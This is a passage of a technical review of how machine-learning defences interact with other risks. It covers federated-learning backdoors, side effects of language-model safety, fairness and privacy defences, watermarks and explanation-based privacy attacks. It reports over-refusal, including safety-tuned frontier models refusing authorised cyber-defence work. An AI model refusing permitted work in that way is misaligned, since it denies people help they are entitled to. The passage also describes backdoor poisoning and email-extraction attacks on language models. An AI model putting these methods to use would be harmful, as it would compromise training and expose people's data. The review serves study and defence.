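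The conflict between privacy and robustness depends on who adds the noise. Allouah and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that the two can help each other if the clients trust the server. The server then needs to protect only the released model, so it can filter the original updates and add noise afterwards.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a defence that clips each client's whole update and adds noise to the average. The backdoor still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Stricter clipping and more noise stopped the backdoor, but also made the word predictor much less accurate.

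### Proofs about hidden updates

Secure aggregation can still allow some checks on clients' updates. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) proposed a framework for aggregation that is both secure and robust. Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a fact about its update without revealing anything else about it.

In RoFL, each client sends a commitment, which hides its update and prevents the client from changing it later. The client also sends a proof that the update's length is within a set limit. The server discards any update without a valid proof and learns only the sum of the others. If the limit in the earlier example is 2, the server discards the attacker's update of −20. The most harmful permitted update is −2, which gives a mean of 0.7 instead of −1.1.

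Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on update size, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with one malicious client among the 30 or 40 in each round. They compared backdoors for common inputs, such as ordinary 7s, with backdoors for rare ones, such as 7s written in the European style.

| Malicious client takes part in | Backdoor for common inputs | Backdoor for rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One round | Fails | Fails |
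| Every round | Stays below 10% success | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 rounds (CIFAR-10) |

Honest clients have few examples of rare inputs, so their updates do little to correct what the attacker teaches the model about those inputs. Lycklama and colleagues argue that no limit on update size can stop this without also preventing the model from learning genuine rare cases. They consider the sustained attack unlikely in large systems, because the attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be selected often enough.

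The limit also needs careful tuning, because the attacker gains influence if it is too loose, and honest clients have to shrink their updates so much that training slows down if it is too tight. A limit of 1.5 times the median update length worked well in these tests, though clients had to reveal the lengths of their updates.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server choose any public check that it can write as a series of additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the check, into encrypted shares, so that a small group of malicious clients can't reconstruct the update. Clients verify one another's proofs. The system removes updates that fail the check and continues with the rest, so one bad update can't halt training. Its guarantees hold only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

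With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, EIFFeL trained an MNIST classifier in 2.4 seconds per round and matched the accuracy of training without poisoning. However, MNIST is an easy task, and each client's work grows with the product of the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the size of the model. Doubling the number of clients therefore quadruples each client's work if the malicious share stays the same. RoFL checks only the size of updates, but its proofs grow much more slowly than the number of values they cover.

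EIFFeL's guarantee that it keeps every honest update assumes that honest updates always pass its check. An honest client with unusual data might fail the check, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say only that such a client would have no incentive to take part. EIFFeL also checks each update separately, so it can't directly apply Krum or a median, which compare updates with one another.

*Armadillo* (2025) also uses a single server to check hidden updates. It notes that RoFL claimed to protect privacy against a malicious server but gave no formal proof. Armadillo's privacy proof doesn't cover an attacker who takes over different clients partway through an aggregation. *VFEFL* (2025) defends against malicious clients with verifiable functional encryption, which lets the server compute a permitted result from encrypted updates and check that they are well formed.

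The computation required still limits what these systems can check. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that developers favour simple statements, such as a limit on size, because stronger guarantees require more computation on clients' devices.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) checks the server as well. Its proof shows that the released model results from applying the published aggregation rule to all submitted updates, so the server can't secretly drop a client or change the result. Checks on the clients' updates are an optional extension. It claims to hide updates from public verifiers and other clients, whereas secure aggregation hides them from the server. A poisoned update that satisfies the published rule still enters the model, and the proof confirms that the server included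 it correctly.

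## Defences for large language models

A large language model uses the same parameters to refuse harmful requests, handle private data and respond to stereotypes. Training it to behave better in one of these areas can therefore change its behaviour in the others.

In preference tuning, developers train the model to favour the better of two answers. In unlearning, they train it to stop producing certain knowledge or behaviour. In model editing, they change only the internal components that seem to cause a problem, such as gender stereotypes. In private fine-tuning, they use DP-SGD to train the model on sensitive documents.

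### Nine measures of risk

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured how a defence against one kind of risk changed other risks. They scored each model on nine measures, with and without the defence.

| Area | Measure | What a higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | An automatic tool rates the answers as more toxic |
| Safety | Misuse | The model refuses fewer harmful instructions |
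| Safety | Over-refusal | The model refuses more harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | The model makes more mistakes in identifying stereotypes |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | The model agrees with more stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias query | The model refuses fewer stereotyping questions |
| Privacy | Privacy judgement | The model's views on privacy differ more from people's |
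| Privacy | Privacy query | The model refuses fewer direct requests for sensitive information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | An attacker extracts more correct email addresses |

The controlled tests covered six defences, each applied to three models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The number before the "B" in each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions.

| Target | Defence | Method |
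|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO | Preference tuning towards safe answers |
| Safety | Safe Unlearning | Unlearning of harmful answers |
| Fairness | Unbias | Unlearning of stereotyped associations |
| Fairness | Task vector | Reversing a parameter change linked to bias |
| Privacy | NPO | Making the text to be forgotten less likely |
| Privacy | RMU | Disrupting the model's internal activations for that text |

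Meng and colleagues also tested 14 defended models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that other developers had released, including some that used model editing or private fine-tuning. They made six comparisons for each model because they left out the three measures in the area that its defence targeted.

### Relative change and small baselines

Meng and colleagues report each effect as a relative change:

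relative change = (score after − score before) / score before × 100%

If the score before the defence is below 0.001, they divide by 0.001 instead, which avoids dividing by zero.

This formula can make a tiny change look large. After DPO, the share of stereotyping questions that Gemma-2-2B failed to refuse rose from 0.21% to 0.42%, a relative change of +100%. After the task-vector defence, the share of direct requests for sensitive information that Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse rose from 46% to 78%. This is a far more serious change, but the formula gives only +68%.

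Meng and colleagues therefore left a comparison out of their totals if the original score was at most 0.05 and the change was smaller than 0.05. For the rest, they ran both models five times with matching random seeds and used a statistical test with a 5% threshold.

| | Comparisons | Risk rose | Risk fell | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| Released models | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
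| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Another risk changed significantly in 128 of the 166 comparisons (77.1%), rising in 83 and falling in 45. Most of this imbalance comes from the released models. In the controlled tests, increases barely outnumbered decreases.

The paper gives both 73 and 69 as the number of comparisons for the released models. The totals support 69, as does excluding 15 of the 84 comparisons. For the controlled tests, the published scores suggest that the exclusion rule should have removed at least 13 comparisons, not 11, but correcting this would hardly change the overall result.

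The count gives small and large changes equal weight. RMU raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with stereotypes from 41.5% to 42.4%, which counts the same as the task-vector defence's 32-point rise in answers to privacy requests. A general loss of ability probably does not explain the changes, because no controlled model lost more than 2.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving.

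### Differences between defences and models

In the controlled tests, fairness defences raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times. Safety defences raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times, and privacy defences raised them 11 times and lowered them 12 times.

Two defences with the same aim can have opposite effects. NPO and RMU are both unlearning methods for privacy, but on Llama-3.2-1B, NPO raised the share of harmful instructions that the model failed to refuse from 37% to 50%, while RMU lowered it to 34%. One defence can also have opposite effects on different models. NPO lowered Llama-3.2-1B's agreement with stereotypes from 75% to 58%, but raised Gemma-2-2B's from 39% to 45%.

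The result can also depend on which risk a defence targets and which it affects as a side effect. Fairness defences raised privacy risks in 14 of 17 comparisons, while privacy defences raised fairness risks in 5 of 15.

The training data may matter as much as the method. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tuned four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on general preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose by 150% on average, from below 0.4 to above 0.8. They also became 25% less truthful and leaked 12% more of the personal information users had given them in the same conversation. But the share of immoral actions they failed to recognise fell from 57% to about 39%.

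In Meng and colleagues' controlled tests, DPO with safety preferences instead lowered agreement with stereotypes in all three models, including from 75% to 29% in Llama-3.2-1B. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness makes a model more likely to agree with users, even when they state a stereotype. Training on safety preferences encourages this less. The two experiments also started from different models, so the preference data may not be the only cause of the different results.

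Some of the apparent benefits of safety defences may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Long, Wang and colleagues found in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* that some jailbreak defences raise refusals for all queries, including harmless ones. Such a defence would improve the scores for stereotyping questions and direct privacy requests, because both scores count refusals. Meng and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the safety defences, because it belongs to the area those defences target, so this explanation is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

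### Tests that miss a leak

A model can refuse direct requests for private data and still reveal it to an attacker who asks differently. Mistral-7B refused every direct request for sensitive information before and after Safe Unlearning, so its privacy query score stayed at zero.

Meng and colleagues also ran an extraction attack on the model, using a collection of emails from the company Enron. They asked for the addresses of named people, and some prompts included real names and addresses as examples. The share of correct answers rose from 33.8% to 54.1%. A developer who used only direct questions would have missed this increase.

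Tests for bias gave a similar result. The model refused all the stereotyping questions before and after the defence, but its agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 19% to 49%.

The extraction attack may overstate how much the model memorised. Company email addresses often follow a pattern, so a model can sometimes guess one from a name and a few examples. Safe Unlearning may have made the model better at guessing or more likely to answer, without increasing what it memorised. The attacker gets more correct addresses in either case.

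Some of the refusal scores are harder to believe. The original Llama-2-7B reportedly refused 80% of harmless requests but only 31% of harmful ones. After DAMA, a model edit meant to reduce gender stereotypes, it refused 96% of harmless requests and 9% of harmful ones. A model that understood the requests would be unlikely to refuse the harmless ones more often. Llama-2-7B is trained to continue text, not to hold conversations, so the automatic classifier may have mistaken irrelevant text for refusals.

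The only test of private fine-tuning has the same problem. A Llama-2-7B model trained on court cases using DP-SGD with ε = 8 failed to refuse 85% of harmful instructions, compared with 73% for a version trained without DP-SGD. But both versions supposedly also refused about 80% or more of harmless requests. One pair of models with results like these is weak evidence about private fine-tuning in general.

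### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Any further training can disturb a model's earlier behaviour, so a side effect may have little to do with the defence itself. To check this, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a risk had risen and trained the original models on school maths problems instead. They matched the learning rate, number of steps, batch size and general method of updating the parameters to those used for the defence.

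| Model and defence | Risk | Change after defence | Change after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, task vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In two cases, maths training lowered the risk that the defence had raised. In the other two, it raised the risk by less than the defence did, so further training alone may explain part of the increase. For Unbias on Llama-3.2-1B, further training may explain more of the increase than the table suggests, because the raw score listed after maths training implies a rise of about 18%, not 10.1%.

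The comparison would be more convincing with other training data. Maths problems contain few of the social situations that the risk tests cover, and ordinary conversations might affect the scores more. Meng and colleagues also chose cases where the risk had already risen, which makes the defences look worse if the rise was partly due to chance in training.

### Neurons that affect two risks

A defence could raise another risk by changing neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, that influence both. Meng and colleagues looked for such neurons in seven cases:

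1. They ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of a word that signals a risk, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful instruction.
2. They kept the top neurons for the targeted risk and for the other risk, and found those on both lists.
3. They turned each shared neuron up and down, and picked out those that raised one risk while lowering the other.
4. They ran the defended model with these neurons reset to their activity in the original model.

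In the five cases where another risk had risen, the reset reversed between 22% and 95% of the rise in the signal word's probability. Resetting random neurons with similar activity from the same layers reversed at most 3.5%. The selected neurons therefore contributed to the change, though the probability of one word is only a rough measure of the risk of a full answer.

Meng and colleagues used this finding to design a remedy called Conflict-Aware Freezing. It keeps the selected neurons' parameters fixed while the developer trains the defence as usual.

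| Model and defence | Other risk | Frozen neurons | Original score | After defence | With freezing | Share of rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 52 | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 83 | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 82 | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | 165 | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |
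| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 82 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |

The 196% means the risk fell below its original level. The 100% represents a small change, because the defence had raised that score by less than one point. All five defences still met their original targets, and MMLU accuracy was within 0.7 points of the original models'.

These results make freezing promising, but they don't show that the choice of neurons caused the improvement. Meng and colleagues don't report a comparison with freezing the same number of random neurons, and training with frozen parameters produces a different model, which might have scored better by chance. They also report only one non-target risk for each frozen model, so freezing could have made another risk worse.

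### Variation between training runs

The five runs behind each comparison measure randomness in how a finished model generates text. They don't show whether the defence would have the same side effect if the developer trained the model again.

For example, the extraction attack's scores on Mistral-7B had a standard deviation of 0.000 across the five runs, so repeating the test only confirmed that the same models gave the same results. Running Safe Unlearning a second time could still produce a model that leaks more or less.

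The large number of tests is a smaller problem. With a 5% threshold, 166 tests would produce about eight false positives if no defence had any side effects, far fewer than the 128 significant changes found. Random variation in text generation could therefore explain some individual changes, but not the overall result. Random variation in training could affect more of the changes, and only repeated training would show how many.

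### Adding a second defence

A provider may add a privacy defence to a model that already has a safety defence. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, a follow-up from the same group, tested whether the later defence weakened the earlier one. They combined two defences each for safety, privacy and fairness in 24 ordered pairs, and tried every pair on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the damage as:

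share of gain lost = (risk after second defence − risk after first) / (original risk − risk after first)

On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, DPO reduced the rate of harmful answers to 46.7%, and NPO then raised it to 51.0%. This undid 23% of DPO's benefit.

In 57 of the 144 tests, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the first defence. Many of these conflicts were small. According to the published figures, 31 undid more than a tenth of the first defence's benefit, including 10 that undid more than half, while the smallest undid 0.04%. These percentages can exaggerate a small change if the first defence achieved little.

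The order in which the defences were applied also mattered. On Llama-3.2-1B, applying RMU after DPO undid 31% of the safety benefit, while applying DPO after RMU slightly improved privacy.

The researchers trained each combination only once, so many individual results might not recur. The clearest pattern involves CAT, a form of adversarial training that teaches a language model to stay safe when someone alters its internal representation of a prompt. Applying CAT after a fairness defence undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness benefit in each of the 12 tests. The loss occurred with both fairness defences on all six models, so chance in training is unlikely to explain it.

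*Defenses at Odds* also proposes a remedy, a penalty applied during the second defence's training whenever the model's internal activations shift towards undoing a change that supported the first defence. In six selected conflicts, the second defence had undone between 4.5% and 70% of the first defence's benefit. With the penalty, the first defence lost none of its benefit, and the second kept at least 97% of its own.

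### Text watermarks and safety behaviour

A text watermark helps people recognise text that a model wrote, whereas an ownership watermark identifies a copied model. The provider can add a text watermark without retraining the model, by changing how it chooses each token. Changing the token choice can also affect whether the model answers a harmful request.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested two kinds on models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The KGW scheme uses the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes green tokens more likely. A detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens:

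z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens and γ is the share of them expected to be green without a watermark. If γ is 0.25, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. Finding 80 gives a z of 4.9, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The Gumbel scheme uses a secret key to generate the random numbers that select each token. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys.

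Both watermarking schemes, KGW and Gumbel, changed safety behaviour, but the direction depended on the model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, mainly because it refused more harmless requests. Its over-refusals rose by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's over-refusals fell by 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9% respectively. Truthfulness fell on all four models in the main experiment, more with KGW than with Gumbel.

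Verma and colleagues explain that the watermark assigns words to its red and green lists without regard to meaning, so a word that helps the model refuse, such as "dangerous", may be on the red list while "ingredients" is on the green one. This explains how a watermark can disturb safety behaviour, but not why Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B moved in opposite directions.

Watermarking may affect how often a model refuses partly by changing the first word of the answer. Chat software usually places the same few tokens before every answer, so a watermark with a fixed key biases the first word in the same way for every prompt. If the key happens to favour a word that begins a refusal, the model could refuse more often in general. This would also explain how the Gumbel scheme can have a large effect with one key but no effect on average across keys. Testing several keys would show whether this explanation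 is right.

Verma and colleagues' remedy is to generate two to four watermarked answers and keep the one that a separate reward model scores highest for quality. This largely restored truthfulness and safety, and sometimes improved on the model without a watermark, although the comparison favours the remedy because that model had only one attempt. Generating extra answers takes more computation but hardly affected detection. With two KGW answers from Llama-8B, the detector missed 6.4% of watermarked texts, compared with 6.5% without the remedy.

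### Frontier models

Comparable tests of current frontier models are hard to find. Meng and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Results from small models may not carry over straightforwardly to larger ones. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Verma and colleagues found that the safety of larger models was less sensitive to the KGW watermark but more sensitive to the Gumbel watermark.

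In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues used 2,390 real examples from a college cyber-defence competition and found that safety-tuned frontier models refuse authorised defensive work when the request resembles an attack. This hinders the people defending the systems, but the study doesn't compare the same models before and after safety training, so it can't show how much of the problem the training caused.

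Outside researchers can rarely compare a commercial model with its earlier version, because companies seldom release the earlier one. The companies could make the comparison themselves, ideally both with and without their filters. Meng and colleagues left out filters that sit outside the model, which can't change its neurons but can still block harmless requests.

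## How far overfitting and memorisation explain the cases

Neurons that influence two risks explain some of the side effects of language-model defences. In most of the other cases, a defence strengthens the traces that training records leave in a model, moves the model's decision boundary, removes a weakness that another defence relies on, or hides information that another defence needs.

| Case | Main mechanism | Role of overfitting or memorisation |
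|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and membership inference | Stronger traces of training records | Large |
| Adversarial training and backdoors | Moved decision boundary, which depends more on conspicuous features such as a sticker | Small |
| Deleting training data | Stronger traces of the remaining records, and a visible change in the model | Large for the onion effect, small for linear models |
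| Differential privacy | Moved decision boundary, and less influence for rare records | Mixed |
| Fairness constraints | Stronger traces of small groups, and a moved decision boundary | Large for membership inference, small for evasion |
| Ownership watermarks | Removal of a weakness that the watermark relies on | Large with DP-SGD, small with adversarial training |
| Federated learning | Hidden information that a filter needs | None for secure aggregation |
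| Language-model defences | Shared neurons, which fit none of the four mechanisms well | Unclear |

Backdoors depend little on memorisation because the model learns a general rule. If 2,500 poisoned pictures carry the same sticker, the model would still learn the trigger with any one of them removed, so each picture's memorisation score is probably close to zero. Linear models can leak data without much overfitting, as Bertran and colleagues showed by reconstructing deleted census records.

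### One explanation for many interactions

Duddu and colleagues conjecture in their survey that overfitting and memorisation underlie unintended interactions between defences and risks. A defence may increase, reduce or rely on overfitting or memorisation, and this changes any other risk that depends on the same cause. The survey identifies factors that influence each cause.

| Factor | Meaning |
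|---|---|
| Dataset size | Number of training records |
| Tail length | How many classes have only a few records |
| Number of attributes | Number of input fields, such as age or education |
| Stable features | How much the model relies on features that still predict the label in data from another source |
| Smoothness | How gently the loss curves, without sharp dips around difficult records |
| Distinguishability | How much the model's visible behaviour differs between datasets, between subgroups or between models |
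| Boundary distance | How far the training records lie from the decision boundary |
| Capacity | Roughly, the size of the model |

In this scheme, dataset size affects overfitting, model capacity affects both overfitting and memorisation, and the other factors affect memorisation. Distinguishability between datasets includes the difference between a model's behaviour on training records and on other records.

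Duddu and colleagues give each defence an upward arrow for a factor if the defence's effectiveness rises with that factor, and a downward arrow if it falls. They do the same for each risk. If a defence's and a risk's arrows for a shared factor point the same way, the rule predicts that the defence will raise the risk. If the arrows point in opposite directions, it predicts that the defence will lower the risk.

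For example, a fairness constraint makes the model behave more similarly across subgroups, so its arrow for that factor points down. Attribute inference works better when the subgroups differ, so its arrow points up. Under the rule, fairness constraints should therefore reduce attribute inference, as demographic parity did in experiments by Aalmoes and colleagues.

The shared factors often lead to conflicting predictions. The developer then has to use what Duddu and colleagues call expert knowledge to decide which factor is dominant. They suggest distinguishability for most inference attacks, and smoothness and boundary distance for evasion and poisoning.

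### The rule applied to adversarial training

Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors.

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Tail length | ↓ | ↑ | Lower |
| Stable features | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Boundary distance | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Difference between members and non-members | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |
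| Capacity | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |

Four factors predict a lower risk and two predict a higher one, yet the risk rose in most of Song and colleagues' experiments. The rule matches this result only if the difference between members and non-members outweighs the other factors.

But this factor is almost the same thing as the risk. If a model behaves more differently on its training records than on other records, an attacker can by definition tell them apart more easily. Duddu and colleagues also took the arrow from adversarial training to this factor from Song and colleagues, whose paper reported the higher membership risk. A developer who didn't already know about that result would therefore have lacked the one arrow needed to predict it.

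Some of the other arrows shouldn't count. Adversarial training works better with more data and a larger network, but using it doesn't add data or enlarge the network. Duddu and colleagues partly allow for this by treating the factors that a defence changes as dominant. If dataset size, tail length and capacity stay the same, three factors remain, and two of them still predict a lower risk.

The arrow for boundary distance is misleading here, because the attacker benefits from the difference in distance between members and non-members. For example, if adversarial training raised the average distance to the boundary from 1.0 to 3.0 for training pictures and from 0.9 to 1.5 for new ones, the training pictures would be safer under the rule because they are further from the boundary. But they would also be much easier to tell from new pictures, as they were in Song and colleagues' experiment,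 where the model was far more robust on its training data.

### Results for other pairs

The same arrows give predictions for several other interactions with known results.

| Defence and risk | Factors predicting higher risk | Factors predicting lower risk | Experimental result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy and evasion | Smoothness, boundary distance | Tail length | Usually higher |
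| Fairness constraints and evasion | Boundary distance | None | Higher |
| Fairness constraints and membership inference | Boundary distance | Stable features | Higher for small subgroups, often lower on average |
| Outlier removal and membership inference | Tail length | None | Higher for the remaining records |
| Adversarial training and unequal accuracy | None | Tail length | Higher |
| Differential privacy and unequal accuracy | None | Tail length | Higher |

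The rule works better for differential privacy and evasion. Duddu and colleagues consider two factors dominant for evasion, and both predict a higher risk. Tursynbek and colleagues had measured both, finding a closer boundary and a rougher loss surface. This prediction is less circular than the one for membership inference because, although boundary distance is nearly a measure of evasion risk, the shape of the loss surface is a separate property.

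Even so, one arrow per defence can't describe a result that depends on the settings. Bu and Zhang's two private models had the same ε but very different robustness. Duddu and colleagues list this finding as an exception and call for research into when privately trained models are also robust.

For outlier removal, the rule makes the right prediction for the wrong reason. The defence's arrow for tail length points up because outliers are easier to find when the data have a long tail. But removing them shortens the tail, which according to the membership arrow should make the remaining records safer. Carlini and colleagues found that removal made those records less safe, because the outliers had been protecting similar records. This onion effect is good evidence that memorisation matters, but not that the arrows can predict its effects.

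The rule is wrong in both cases of unequal accuracy, as Duddu and colleagues acknowledge. Tail length describes how many classes are rare, but unequal treatment concerns groups of people, and a minority's records may all belong to common classes, such as "will repay" and "won't repay".

### Fairness training and data reconstruction

The survey covers 56 pairs, each combining one of seven defences with one of eight risks. Duddu and colleagues found no earlier experiments for 14 of the pairs. They tested their predictions for two of these, which they chose because they already had suitable code.

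One test examined whether fairness training lowers the risk of data reconstruction, as the rule predicts. Reconstruction is easier when the model behaves differently across subgroups, and fairness training reduces those differences. The model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. During training, a second network was trained to infer the person's race and sex from the prediction, and the developers penalised the model when those inferences were correct. The attacker trained a decoder to recover a hidden record's attributes from the model's prediction alone.

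In the table, a higher reconstruction loss means that the attacker did worse.

| Input attributes | Reconstruction loss, ordinary → fair | Accuracy, ordinary → fair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 → 0.95 | 84.4% → 78.0% |
| 20 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 84.7% → 80.3% |
| 30 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 84.4% → 79.5% |

With ten attributes, the prediction was correct. The model also became much fairer. The sex less often predicted to have a high income received that prediction at 30% of the other sex's rate before the change and at 91% afterwards.

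The benefit disappeared with 20 attributes. Duddu and colleagues had expected this, because more attributes make a record harder to reconstruct from any model. With 20 attributes, the attacker did almost as badly against the ordinary model as against the fair model with ten, so there was little left for fairness training to improve.

With ten attributes, lower accuracy may explain part of the benefit, since a less accurate prediction can carry less information about the person. Duddu and colleagues rule this out because the fair models had similar accuracy with different numbers of attributes. But that comparison doesn't account for the 6-point drop in accuracy from the ordinary model to the fair one. It would be better to compare the fair model with an ordinary model weakened to 78% accuracy.

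The test also provides little evidence about memorisation, because the attacker reconstructed records that the model had not trained on and so couldn't have memorised. The test supports the arrow for differences between subgroups, but not the claim that memorisation explains it.

### Explanations and distribution inference

The other test concerned explanations, extra outputs that indicate why a model made a prediction. Duddu and colleagues tested attributions, a kind of explanation that scores the influence of each input attribute, such as +0.6 for education and −0.2 for age. The survey counts explanations as a fairness defence because they can help people find bias.

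Explanations differ between models trained on different data, and distribution inference relies on those differences, so the rule predicts a higher risk. The attacker tried to use attributions to work out whether women made up half of the people in the census training data or some other share. The table gives the attack's accuracy in telling 50% from 10% for three attribution methods. Random guessing would score 50%.

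| Input attributes | Parameters | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 706,000 | 81.1% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| 25 | About 716,000 | 66.1% | 73.6% | 59.4% |
| 35 | About 726,000 | 50.4% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| 42 | 733,314 | 69.9% | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| 42 | 274,434 | 62.6% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| 42 | 44,162 | 53.3% | 50.9% | 62.4% |
| 42 | 5,762 | 47.6% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

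Attributions from the largest networks clearly revealed information about the training data. But the comparison with blind guessing doesn't show that releasing attributions raises the risk, because an attacker might have learned just as much from the predictions alone. Duddu and colleagues say they wanted to find out only whether explanations leak this information.

The paper concludes that the attack becomes less accurate with more attributes because the model memorises each one less. The first three rows of the table fit this explanation, but the attack recovered with all 42 attributes. For Integrated Gradients, its accuracy fell to chance at 35 attributes and rose to 69.9% at 42. The standard deviations over ten runs were at most about three points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the rise.

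How the attributes were chosen may explain some of the pattern. The researchers kept the 15, 25 or 35 attributes most relevant to the prediction, so adding attributes also lowered their average relevance. The last attributes added might help little in predicting income but be closely related to the share of women. Adding attributes in several random orders would separate the effect of their number from the effect of which ones were included.

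The attack reached 59.9% with DeepLIFT and 56.8% with SmoothGrad, so the 35-attribute model was still leaking at least some information. The classifier trained on Integrated Gradients may have scored near chance only because it failed to find that information.

The results for model size are more consistent, since every method leaked more as the network grew. Duddu and colleagues attribute this to greater memorisation. Overfitting can't explain the difference because it was about the same in all four networks, which were about 82% accurate on new records and almost perfect on the training data. Memorisation is therefore a plausible cause, but the researchers inferred it from network size and didn't measure any record's memorisation score.

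### How explanations reveal training records

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) had already tested whether an attacker could infer membership from the variance of an attribution, which measures how widely its scores spread. For a record far from the decision boundary, small changes to the record hardly affect the prediction, so the scores might be 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Near the boundary, they might be 2, −3 and 1. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" when the variance is low.

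The attack needs no correct label, only the explanation. Shokri and colleagues tested it on six datasets.

| Data | Training accuracy minus test accuracy | Attack using the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 25 points | Worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 46 points | Worked |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 points | Failed |
| CIFAR-100 | 68 points | Failed |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 3 points | Failed |
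| Adult (census records) | 0 points | Failed |

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, names overfitting as a main cause of membership inference, and the last two rows fit the view that the attack needs it. Overfitting may make a leak possible, but the attacker still has to find a signal that shows it. The CIFAR models overfitted heavily, yet the attack failed because the variance differed so much from one picture to the next that it hid any difference between members and non-members.

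Shokri and colleagues also varied the number of input features in artificial data. With up to about 100 features, the size of the attribution scores had almost no relation to membership. A relation appeared at around 1,000 to 10,000 features, then weakened as the number grew further and the model failed to learn even its training data. Because the effect rises and then falls, a single up or down arrow can't represent it.

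The explanation added nothing once the attacker knew the model's loss on a record. Explanations therefore help an attacker most when the service returns only a label and an explanation, or when the attacker doesn't know the correct label.

Attacks on SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over many noisy copies of the input, did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues warn that such methods rely on unrealistic inputs, which can make their explanations less faithful to the model.

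More recent attacks may be stronger. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and report that the methods' default settings leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work found. The first version of their attack was weak. On CIFAR-10, it identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would identify 0.1%.

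The improved attack used a shadow model trained on part of the target's own training data, with the shadow model's non-members taken from a different source. The reported result is the best of 20 runs. These choices suit a worst-case audit, but few attackers would already hold some of the training records. If the non-members in the final test also came from a different source, the attack may have partly detected a picture's source rather than whether the model had trained on it.

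Ben Hmida and colleagues reduced the leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while explanation quality fell by less than 3.3% on average. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for safer settings. For the others, they capped extreme scores, set very small ones to zero and added noise. These changes don't require retraining the model, but unlike differential privacy, they give no guarantee against a better attack.

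Some explanations disclose training data directly. Influence-based methods return the training records that most affected a prediction, and Shokri and colleagues used them to reconstruct almost all of some datasets. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities faced a particularly high risk.

### How explanations help attackers copy a model

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's prediction. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant with a monthly income of $3,000 and explains that $4,100 would have been enough. An attacker who wants to copy the bank's model now knows roughly where its decision boundary lies.

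*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) reports that attackers could make accurate copies this way with few queries. When the service tried to make its explanations more trustworthy by offering several different counterfactuals for each refusal, the copies improved further.

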